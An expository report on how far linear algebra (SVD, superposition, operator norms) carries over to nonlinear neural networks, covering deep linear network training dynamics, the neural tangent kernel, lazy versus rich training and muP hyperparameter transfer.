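# Can large nonlinear neural networks be understood the way linear algebra is, and what can interpretability contribute?

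## What linear algebra explains and what a nonlinearity takes away

Linear algebra studies lists of numbers and the simplest rules for turning one list into another. Each of these rules can be written as a matrix, and nearly all the arithmetic in artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image generators, is matrix multiplication. Between the multiplications are small steps called nonlinearities, which do not follow these rules, so the theory that fully covers a single matrix does not cover a network. Researchers in deep learning theory (which studies the training of networks with many layers) and interpretability (which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks) have both tried to recover parts of that theory. To judge how far they have succeeded, and whether they can explain what changes when a network grows, we need to know what linear algebra can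 explain where it applies.

### Vectors, matrices and linear maps

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra* gives the example (−1.1, 0, 3.6, −7.2), which has dimension 4 because it has four entries. A vector can represent an image by the brightness of each pixel, or a word by the few thousand numbers a language model has learned for it. Two vectors of the same dimension add entry by entry, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies every entry.

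A function f from vectors to vectors is a linear map if it meets two conditions, for all vectors x and y and every number k:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) (additivity)

f(kx) = k f(x) (homogeneity)

Linear functions are manageable because every linear map from n numbers to m numbers is multiplication by a unique matrix, a table with m rows and n columns, as Boyd and Lall state in *Linear functions*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The entry in row i and column j is the factor by which the jth input contributes to the ith output, so a zero in row 2, column 7 means that the second output does not depend on the seventh input. Rotating the plane and taking a running sum are both linear. Multiplying two inputs together is nonlinear. Adding a fixed nonzero number to the result of a linear function also makes it nonlinear, strictly speaking, because doubling the input no longer doubles the output.

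### Four results that hold for every matrix

Let A be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), but it is hard to see from this formula alone what A does to the plane. Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, turns the grid by 45 degrees to make the effect of matrices like this one easier to see. A multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 3 and leaves vectors along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) unchanged. Any vector is a sum of one piece in each direction. For example, (3, 1) is 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1). Tripling the first piece and keeping the second gives (7, 5), which matches the formula. These two directions are the modes of A, the independent components of the problem, and their strengths are 3 and 1.

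Every matrix splits in this way. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as A = UΣVᵀ (Higham, 2020, *What Is the Singular Value Decomposition?*). The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which lists the strengths, called singular values, from largest to smallest. Boyd and Lall, in *Singular Value Decomposition*, read the formula as a procedure that finds how much of the input lies along each input direction, multiplies each amount by its singular value, and rebuilds the result along the output directions. The input and output directions coincide in the example above because that matrix is symmetric, but they usually differ. The shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which slides the top of a square sideways, has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. For the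 larger one, the input direction is about 58 degrees from the horizontal and the output direction is about 32.

The list of all the strengths, or singular values, is the spectrum, and it shows how much of a matrix one can discard. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, keeping the k strongest modes gives the best approximation with k modes, and for inputs of length 1 the largest error equals the first strength left out. Austin applies this to a black-and-white image of 15 by 25 pixels. Its 375 entries contain only three modes, so 123 numbers can store it. When a scanner adds noise, the three large strengths stay near 14, 5 and 3 while the fourth is only 0.21, and deleting the fourth mode and all weaker ones cleans up the picture.

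Linearity also allows prediction from a few tests. A maps (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 2). These two results determine every other output, so (3, 1) must map to 3·(2, 1) + 1·(1, 2) = (7, 5). The tests can use any basis, which is a minimal set of vectors that can be multiplied by numbers and added to produce all the others. A linear map with a thousand inputs takes a thousand tests, after which its output for any input can be calculated. Physicists call this the principle of superposition, while interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean the packing of many concepts into fewer dimensions. *Linear Systems and Review*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, uses the principle to explain radio tuning. The circuit's response to two stations is the sum of its responses to each, and turning the dial makes one of the two responses far larger. The chapter explains that linear systems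 matter so much "because we can solve them!", whereas nonlinear equations can ordinarily be solved only numerically.

The worst case for a matrix is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. This equals the largest singular value. For A it is 3, because A turns the circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. Because A is additive, the distance between two outputs is also at most 3 times the distance between their inputs. Two inputs within 0.01 of each other, anywhere in the plane, have outputs within 0.03. The bound is exact, since inputs that differ along (1, 1) reach it. Finding it doesn't require a search through inputs, because a standard algorithm, which Higham dates to the late 1960s, computes the singular values directly.

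These results don't depend on A being 2-by-2, so a student who understands them for that case also understands them for larger matrices. The decomposition exists for a matrix of any shape, and the same theorems and algorithm apply to a matrix with a million columns, although the computation takes longer.

### What ReLU does to a stack of matrices

Neural networks are, as Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, puts it, matrices stacked together in fairly simple ways. A small one computes

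f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ multiplies the input x, and the network adds a fixed vector b₁, the bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative entry with zero. The resulting numbers are activations, one for each neuron in the layer. A second matrix and a second bias turn them into the output. The entries of the matrices and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Deep networks repeat the pattern of matrix, bias and nonlinearity many times. Language models also use other nonlinear steps, such as attention, which multiplies together quantities computed from the input.

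Without the nonlinearity, depth would add nothing to what a network can compute. W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, so a hundred layers would collapse into one. (Biases would not prevent this; they would merge into a single fixed vector.) Suppose W₁ turns a number x into the pair (x, −x), and W₂ adds the two entries of a pair. Together they compute x − x = 0. With ReLU in between, the same two matrices compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x and which no single matrix can compute.

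The gain has a price, and one line of arithmetic is enough to show it:

ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 + 0 = 1, while ReLU(1 + (−1)) = ReLU(0) = 0.

ReLU breaks additivity but keeps part of homogeneity, because ReLU(kx) = k ReLU(x) whenever k is positive. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number therefore multiplies its output by the same number, whatever the network's depth. This rule fails for negative numbers because additivity is lost. An additive function would satisfy f(x) + f(−x) = f(0) = 0, so f(−x) would equal −f(x).

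A nonlinearity weakens each of the four results in a different way. ReLU maps (1, −1), a vector along the weaker mode of the matrix A, to (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). An input along one mode becomes an output spread over two, so decomposing each matrix in a network does not necessarily decompose the network. Prediction from a basis fails on the absolute-value network, which outputs 1 for the input 1. If the network were linear, that single test would determine its output for every input, and the output for −1 would be −1, but it is actually 1.

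The worst-case bound still holds in a ReLU network because ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. The product of the layers' operator norms therefore still limits how far apart two outputs can be, given the distance between their inputs. But this limit is loose. In the absolute-value network, both matrices have norm √2, which gives a bound of 2, while the true worst case is 1. This gap can multiply from layer to layer. No theorem of comparable generality describes how a network's behaviour changes as it gains neurons, so researchers rely largely on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between loss and size, data and compute.

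Researchers can read every parameter of a network and record every activation, yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than to anything hidden, since the architecture, data and training rule are all visible but interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

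### Three uses of "linear" and two of "scaling"

Researchers who call a network or a model of it "linear" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Simon and colleagues give the deep linear network as an example of a model that is linear in its inputs. Deleting every nonlinearity from a deep network leaves f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, which is a linear map of x when the matrices are fixed. The output is far from linear in the parameters, though. Doubling every matrix in a ten-layer network of this type multiplies the output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training is therefore a nonlinear process, even though the trained network is equivalent to a single matrix.

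Or a model can be linear in its parameters. This is what "linear model" means in *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, which gives the general form as

f(x) = φ₁(x)θ₁ + φ₂(x)θ₂ + ⋯ + φ_d(x)θ_d.

The θs are the parameters, and each φ can be any function of the input, including a nonlinear one. The graph of θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃x² is a parabola, but the model is still linear in its parameters because doubling the θs doubles the output. Fitting such a model by least squares is a problem in linear algebra. Theorists can make a network linear in this sense by replacing it with its best linear approximation around the parameters it had before training.

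According to the linear representation hypothesis, a trained network represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions in the space of a layer's activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the degree to which its feature is present. Only the storage is linear, since the feature may be a highly nonlinear pattern in the input and the layers that read it can process it nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as an open problem why some features are represented linearly and others are not.

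"Scaling" causes a similar confusion. In linear algebra, scaling a vector means multiplying it by a number, as in the homogeneity condition. In machine learning, scaling means making a model larger or training it on more data or with more compute. From here on, this report uses "scaling" only in the machine-learning sense and calls multiplying an input by a number "rescaling the input". The two are largely unrelated. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, but this doesn't help predict what a network with twice as many neurons would learn, because that network would be a different function with different parameters.

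### A solved model can still be hard to read

Linear models can also be hard to understand, so ReLU is not the only reason people fail to understand networks. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that the common belief that they are mixes up several kinds of transparency. Linear models do have what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, meaning one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. But a linear model with enough inputs can be harder than a compact neural network to hold in mind and work through by hand. Its weights may also lack an intuitive meaning, because engineers often have to process its inputs heavily before it performs as well as a network does on raw ones, and the processed inputs mean little to anyone.

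A linear model's weights can mislead even when its inputs are familiar. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Correlated inputs make this worse. Suppose two thermometers side by side always give nearly the same reading. A model that weights them 1 and 0 makes almost the same predictions as one that weights them 50 and −49, but someone reading the second set of weights would conclude that the second thermometer pushes the answer strongly downward. With millions of correlated inputs, a computer can still solve the model and find its spectrum and norm, but a person reading the weights may learn very little. Looking at the modes instead may not help, because each is typically a mixture of all the inputs, and no theorem guarantees that the mixture corresponds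 to anything a person has a word for.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) can serve as a reply to Lipton, though it measures interpretability differently. It ranks classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions, such as how few input entries would have to change to reverse one. On this measure, and under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models are provably more interpretable than neural networks. This advantage helps someone who has a computer and a precise question, but it doesn't make a linear model with a million weights readable to a person.

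Work on neural networks should therefore fairly be judged by what linear algebra achieves, which does not include readability. This standard has four requirements. A method should split a network's computation into parts that can be studied separately and then added back together. A limited number of tests should let someone predict the output for untried inputs. There should be a computable, reasonably tight limit on the worst the network can do over all inputs. Conclusions about a small network should carry over to a large one. Linear algebra meets all four requirements exactly and simultaneously for a matrix. For a network, each has to be checked separately, and meeting one does not establish whether the others are met.

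## Deep linear networks: learning that can be solved exactly

The simplest deep linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, is equivalent to a single matrix once trained, but its training is a nonlinear process. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of training under a few assumptions. Simon and colleagues still count deep linear networks as one of the two main solvable models of learning. (The other, a network made linear in its parameters, leads to the neural tangent kernel.)

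### From two matrices to one equation

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the steps are small enough, they amount to continuous motion. For squared error, the two matrices move according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ

The data affect the equations only through Σ, the correlations among the inputs, and C, the correlations between inputs and outputs. Time t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The equations are nonlinear because they contain products of three weight matrices.

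Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, which have been preprocessed so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Σ is then the identity matrix and drops out, so the network has to learn C. For example, if the correct outputs come from the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then C = A, with modes of strength 3 and 1.

They next assume that the starting weights are aligned with the target. They write the target's singular value decomposition as C = USVᵀ and choose starting weights W₁ = RD₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UD₂Rᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). W₁ then sends each input mode of the target to its own direction in the hidden layer, and W₂ sends that direction to the matching output mode. In general, the modes compete for hidden directions, but from this start the competition terms are zero and stay zero, so each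 mode evolves independently of the others.

What remains for each mode is its strength a in W₁, its strength b in W₂, and its target strength s:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so a² − b² never changes. This is a conservation law, like the conservation of energy in mechanics. If both strengths start out small, they stay nearly equal, and the learned strength u = ab obeys

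du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a ceiling. While u is tiny it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

### Steps from smooth equations

For the matrix A, with both modes starting at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

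| Target strength s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

The strong mode is nearly complete before the weak one has visibly begun. At 2τ the learned strengths are about 2.95 and 0.05, and the network computes approximately the matrix whose four entries are all 1.5. It maps (3, 1) to roughly (6, 6), while the correct output is (7, 5). By the Eckart–Young theorem, this matrix is about the best one-mode approximation to the target. The loss, ½(3 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)², starts near 5, drops to about 0.5, levels off, and then falls to zero.

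A smaller starting value makes the steps sharper because it lengthens the delay before each mode rises but not the rise itself. With a starting value of 0.000001, the modes are half learned at 2.49τ and 6.91τ, but each takes exactly as long as before to climb from 10% to 90%.

Depth causes the waiting. A single matrix trained on the same data obeys du/dt = (s − u)/τ, so every mode reaches half its target at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. With D matrices in a row and equal starting strengths, Saxe and colleagues derive

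du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)/τ,

which contains both cases above. For three matrices, growth near zero follows u^(4/3), which for tiny u is far slower than u, so the plateau is longer and the rise that ends it more abrupt.

The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In the example, the gradient is zero when the learned strengths are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) or (3, 1), and only the last is a minimum. Two-matrix linear networks have no bad local minima where training could get stuck permanently. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than the target has modes, training ends with the strongest modes that fit.

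Researchers call this preference for a few strong modes a low-rank bias. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero modes. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradient estimates and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen the bias. They also mention the hypothesis that it helps networks generalise, since weak modes are often noise, as in Austin's scanned image.

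The bias depends as much on the training method as on the network. Muon, a newer optimiser, roughly equalises the strengths of all modes in each update before applying it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a theorem by Vasudeva and colleagues that a deep linear network trained with an idealised version of Muon learns all its modes at once and never passes near the saddles.

### Dropping the aligned start

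The formula above assumes that the network starts aligned with the modes of the target, which it has yet to learn. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that small random starts follow nearly the same curves, with some delay. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) explains why, for whitened inputs and a start in which W₁ is random and W₂ is zero. Early in training, the network's modes turn towards those of the target while their strengths stay close to zero. The alignment is called "silent" because the loss doesn't change during this phase. The strengths grow only later, starting with the strongest modes. If ρ sets the size of the starting weights, then after a time c·log(1/ρ) the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2c), which agrees with the formula when ρ is small.

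Martin and colleagues also let the number of modes grow in proportion to the size of the input. The separate learning steps then merge into a continuous progression from strong modes to weak ones, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against mode-by-mode learning.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on a network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity. The training data paired 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that inputs on the same branch shared features. Strong modes correspond to the broad branches. The strengths of the modes rose in the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks also qualitatively reproduce much of what psychologists had modelled with nonlinear ones, such as the way infants learn broad categories before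 fine ones. But tanh is almost linear near zero, where training starts, and Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement to depend on the problem and to break down once a network enters its nonlinear range.

Experiments on classifiers show the same preference for simple structure. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier can account for most of a nonlinear network's gains early in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme case, using data in which any one of several features was enough to classify every example. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the others left their performance perfect. This preference is stronger than the linear model's, which learns weak modes late but does eventually learn them.

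Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism that covers both linear and nonlinear networks. A wide network can behave exactly like a narrow one, for instance when two ReLU neurons have proportional weights, and gradient flow preserves that relation. The best solution of the narrow network is typically a saddle point of the wide one. Training can move from one such saddle to the next, each time adding one effective unit, which is a mode in a linear network, a kink in the graph of a ReLU network, or a head in an attention model.

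Their theory also separates two causes of the steps. In linear networks, the steps come from differences between the strengths in the data. In linear self-attention (attention without its exponential step, which despite the name is nonlinear in the input), they come from random differences between the heads' starting weights, because a head with a small lead grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations, where making all the target strengths equal removed every plateau except the first in the linear network but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, whereas adding heads to the attention model sped up learning, so the effect of scaling differs even between two of the simplest architectures. The analysis of training covers only two-layer models, and Zhang and colleagues expect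 it to fail for large random starting weights and probably for tanh networks in general.

In a deep linear network, the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers stays constant during training. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the rate at which an activation function σ breaks this conservation law. The rate depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero for linear and ReLU networks and very small near the origin for smooth functions such as tanh. The law therefore holds well enough during the first plateau to predict how long the plateau lasts. If r layers start with weights of size ε and the others start at ordinary size, the plateau's length is proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. With four small layers, for example, making their initial weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred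 times longer. Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant on a single condition using MNIST (handwritten digits), then closely predicted plateau lengths for other starting scales and for CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

They also found that when a network has a single output, several features of the target emerge together in this first escape. This fits the linear theory, because C then has only one row and therefore only one mode.

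For deep ReLU networks, proofs cover only the beginning of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that along the fastest route away from the origin, the weight matrices in the deeper layers approach rank one. The bound tightens slowly, since going sixteen times deeper only halves the maximum size of the second mode relative to the first. They conjecture that training then continues from saddle to saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

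### Why no general model is nonlinear in both senses

A deep linear network can learn only linear functions, so it cannot learn the absolute-value function. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output for both is 1. The input–output correlation is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the target strength s is zero and the network has nothing to learn. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons can fit both points. Rawal and DeWeese also have to exclude such cases, because their escape time is inversely proportional to the size of this correlation.

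In a deep linear network, training depends on the data only through Σ and C. Adding a nonlinearity removes this main simplification. In a ReLU network, the gradient also depends on which inputs activate which neurons, and this changes as the weights change. Two data sets with the same Σ and C can therefore lead to very different training.

ReLU networks also have fewer conserved quantities than linear ones. In a linear network with 100 hidden neurons, gradient flow preserves every entry of the symmetric matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which has 5,050 distinct entries. With ReLU, it generally preserves only the 100 on the diagonal. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) identifies the lack of universal invariants as the key difficulty in describing what such networks learn. Most theorists therefore make assumptions about the data, for example that a straight boundary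 separates the classes or that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

The solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters are special cases, and Simon and colleagues see no framework that unifies them. In a single-index model, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors and the output depends on only one direction, y = g(w·x) for some nonlinear function g. In a multi-index model, the output depends on a few directions. Theorists can then track a few numbers, such as how closely the neurons' weights align with w, instead of every parameter. They have proved that nonlinear networks learn these functions from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because the networks find the relevant directions, while kernel methods use features fixed in advance. The proofs assume that only a few directions matter, and nobody knows how closely natural images or text fit this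 assumption.

Quadratic activations take a different route back to linear algebra. If each hidden neuron squares its input and the network adds up the results, then

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (w_m·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = WᵀW and the rows of W are the w's.

The output is quadratic in x and in the weights but linear in the matrix M, so the modes of M again describe what the network has learned. Researchers have derived precise training dynamics and scaling laws for wide networks of this type. Such a network can fit the two points that the linear network could not, since 1² = (−1)² = 1. It still can't compute the absolute value for every input, because a two-layer network with squared activations produces only quadratic functions, however many neurons it has.

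## Linearising a network in its parameters

The other main solvable model is a network made linear in its parameters. It can learn functions that are nonlinear in the input, so it avoids the main limitation of deep linear networks. Training it is a problem in linear algebra.

### From a network to a kernel

Let θ₀ be the list of a network's parameters before training. For parameters θ close to θ₀, the best linear approximation to the output is

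f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient, which lists the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter at θ₀. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The entries of g(x) act as fixed, usually nonlinear functions of the input, and training only chooses how much of each to use. A linearised ReLU network can therefore fit the absolute value, which no deep linear network can.

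Suppose the training loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and write eᵢ for the output on training input xᵢ minus the correct answer. Gradient descent in small steps then changes the output on any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −[K(x, x₁)e₁ + … + K(x, xₙ)eₙ], where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how similar two inputs are by how much a small training step on one changes the output on the other. If K(x, x′) is zero, a small training step on x′ doesn't change the output on x. Every network obeys this equation, but K normally changes as the parameters move. In the linearised network K is constant, and its values on the n training inputs form a symmetric n-by-n matrix. The errors split into components along the modes of this matrix, and the component along a mode of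 strength λ shrinks as e^(−λt), regardless of the other modes.

Suppose two training inputs have the kernel matrix A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The network starts with output zero on every input, and the correct answers are 3 and 1. Apart from its sign, the initial error is 2(1, 1) + (1, −1). At t = 1, about 5% of the first part remains (e⁻³) and 37% of the second (e⁻¹). Every mode starts to shrink immediately, so there are no plateaus, unlike in a deep linear network.

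The final prediction for a new input also follows from the kernel. If the new input has similarity 1 to both training inputs, the inverse of the kernel matrix gives each training answer a weight of one third, and the prediction is (3 + 1)/3, or about 1.33. Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

Jacot and colleagues computed the strongest modes for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST. The first, which is almost the same for every image, had strength 0.0457, and the next two had 0.00108 and 0.00078. A linearised network therefore learns the first mode about 42 times faster than the second. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, because the weakest modes, which are learned last, tend to be noise. How quickly the strengths fall off also affects how loss depends on the amount of data.

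### Why very wide networks stay close to linear

The approximation is only useful if the parameters stay near θ₀ during training. In very wide networks they can. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ·x)],

whose parameters start as random numbers of about size 1. The random terms largely cancel, and the factor 1/√m keeps their sum at about size 1 as well. Each parameter affects the output only slightly, by about 1/√m per unit of movement. But training moves all the parameters in directions that help, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If each moves by about 1/√m, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to fit the data. The terms that the linear approximation omits involve products of two movements, so they add up to only about m × (1/√m)³ = 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01.

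Jacot and colleagues proved a version of this for networks of any depth with a smooth nonlinearity. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random starting values and stays constant during training. In their experiments with four-layer ReLU networks, 200 training steps visibly increased the kernel at width 500 but barely changed it at width 10,000. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that real networks of practical widths closely match their linearised versions across several architectures, training methods and loss functions (*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, 2019).

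### The output multiplier

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is not the underlying cause. A network with only two parameters can also behave linearly. Let

f(x) = α(aw − 1)x,

where a and w both start at 1, so the output starts at zero, and let the correct function be 3x. The number α is a fixed output multiplier. The linear approximation replaces aw − 1 with (a − 1) + (w − 1), and training it moves both parameters by 3/(2α).

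If α = 1, the linear model ends with a = w = 2.5, where the real network has slope 2.5² − 1 = 5.25, far from the target of 3. If α = 30, the linear model ends with a = w = 1.05, where the real network has slope 30 × (1.05² − 1) = 3.075. With the larger multiplier, the parameters move much less to reach the target, so the curvature of aw hardly matters.

| | α = 1 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| a and w in the trained linear model | 2.5 | 1.05 |
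| Real network's slope at those values | 5.25 | 3.075 |
| a and w in the trained real network | 2 | about 1.049 |
| Growth of the kernel while the real network trains | 4 times | 1.1 times |

Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when a model stays close to its linear approximation throughout. For squared error, they give a sufficient condition, which is that

κ = (distance from starting output to target) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

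is much less than 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivative sizes by α, so κ falls as 1/α if the starting output is zero. In the example, κ is 1.5/α, which is 1.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The argument covers almost any smooth model, whether or not it is a neural network.

It also explains the effect of width. The factor 1/√m in the wide network equals √m × (1/m), so the network averages over its neurons and multiplies the result by √m, which grows as the network widens.

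### What a lazy network fails to learn

In the lazy regime, training barely changes the activations of hidden neurons on a given input. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers still contribute to learning, since many tiny changes add up at the output. But the network can only combine the random features it started with. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, all the definitions require at least that hidden activations change, and in the infinitely wide lazy limit these activations stay fixed.

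This increases the amount of data needed to learn a target with a simple hidden structure. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a network with three ReLU neurons and 100 inputs. With the factor 1/√m, wider networks became lazy and generalised poorly. With the factor 1/m, the test error stayed near zero for large m, because the neurons could turn towards the three directions on which the target depends. Theories based on the lazy regime therefore often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

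Chizat and colleagues also tested two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with and without an output multiplier of ten million. The multiplier reduced the accuracy of a ResNet from 91.0% to 56.7% and that of a VGG-11 from 89.7% to 61.7%. These gaps exaggerate the value of learned features, because the lazy networks (those with the multiplier) also did badly on their training data, at 55.0% and 61.0%. Chizat and colleagues attribute such failures to poor conditioning, which means that some modes are so weak that training hardly reaches them. A linearised network designed to avoid this reached 77.4%, and two other methods with fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. The ordinary networks still beat these by 6 to 14 percentage points, although differences in data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) may explain part of that.

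### A wide limit in which features change

Replacing 1/√m with 1/m gives a different infinite-width limit. Each parameter affects the output by only about 1/m, so if the learning rate grows in proportion to m, each parameter and the output both change by about 1. Hidden features therefore change however wide the network is, which researchers call the rich regime. Theorists can describe how the distribution of all neurons moves during training instead of tracking individual neurons.

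Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 200-neuron network trained to match the outputs of a three-neuron network. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three correct directions. When the multiplier was 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Training in this limit is nonlinear, so the solution by modes no longer applies. The limit has still been very useful in practice for choosing learning rates. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains how the effect of a learning rate depends on width, using a small linear network, f(x) = (v·u)x, where u and v are lists of n weights. Under the standard rules, the entries of u start at about size 1 and those of v at about 1/√n. One training step with learning rate 1 changes u to u + θv and v to v + θu, where θ depends on the error. The new output includes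 the term θ(u·u)x, which is about θnx, so the same learning rate produces a jump 100 times larger at width 10,000 than at width 100.

Dividing the learning rate by n everywhere would prevent the jump, but it would also make wide networks lazy. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) instead adjusts each layer differently. In this example, it starts the entries of v at about 1/n, multiplies the learning rate for u by n, and divides the learning rate for v by n. The term that comes from u·u then has about the same size at every width, and no other term in the new output grows with n. Simon and colleagues describe a more general result: every way of scaling these settings by powers of width either makes training trivial or makes it explode, or else falls into one of two groups. Features stay frozen in one group and change in the other, which includes μP.

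Engineers can therefore tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard rules. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. With settings found on a 40-million-parameter language model, a 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

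This partly meets the requirement that conclusions about small networks carry over to large ones, but it covers training settings, and we can infer little from it about what the large model will learn. *Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay, two methods of limiting overfitting, among the settings that don't transfer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP doesn't directly cover training on more data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer across depth, and cites a large experiment in which a different parameterisation did no worse than μP.

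The theory also doesn't fully explain why transfer works in practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, which covers linear networks. The infinite-width argument shows that the best settings converge as width grows, but Simon and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why they do so at widths far smaller than the number of training examples.

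### Training at the edge of stability

Linearisation also fails to describe the loss surface. A model that is linear in its parameters has a quadratic squared-error loss, so the curvature of the loss is the same everywhere. Along a direction with curvature S, the loss at displacement x from the minimum is ½Sx², and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this multiplier is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in size at every step. With η = 0.01, the threshold is S = 200. At S = 190, x shrinks by 10% per step, while at S = 210 it grows by 10% per step and is more than 100 times larger after 50 steps.

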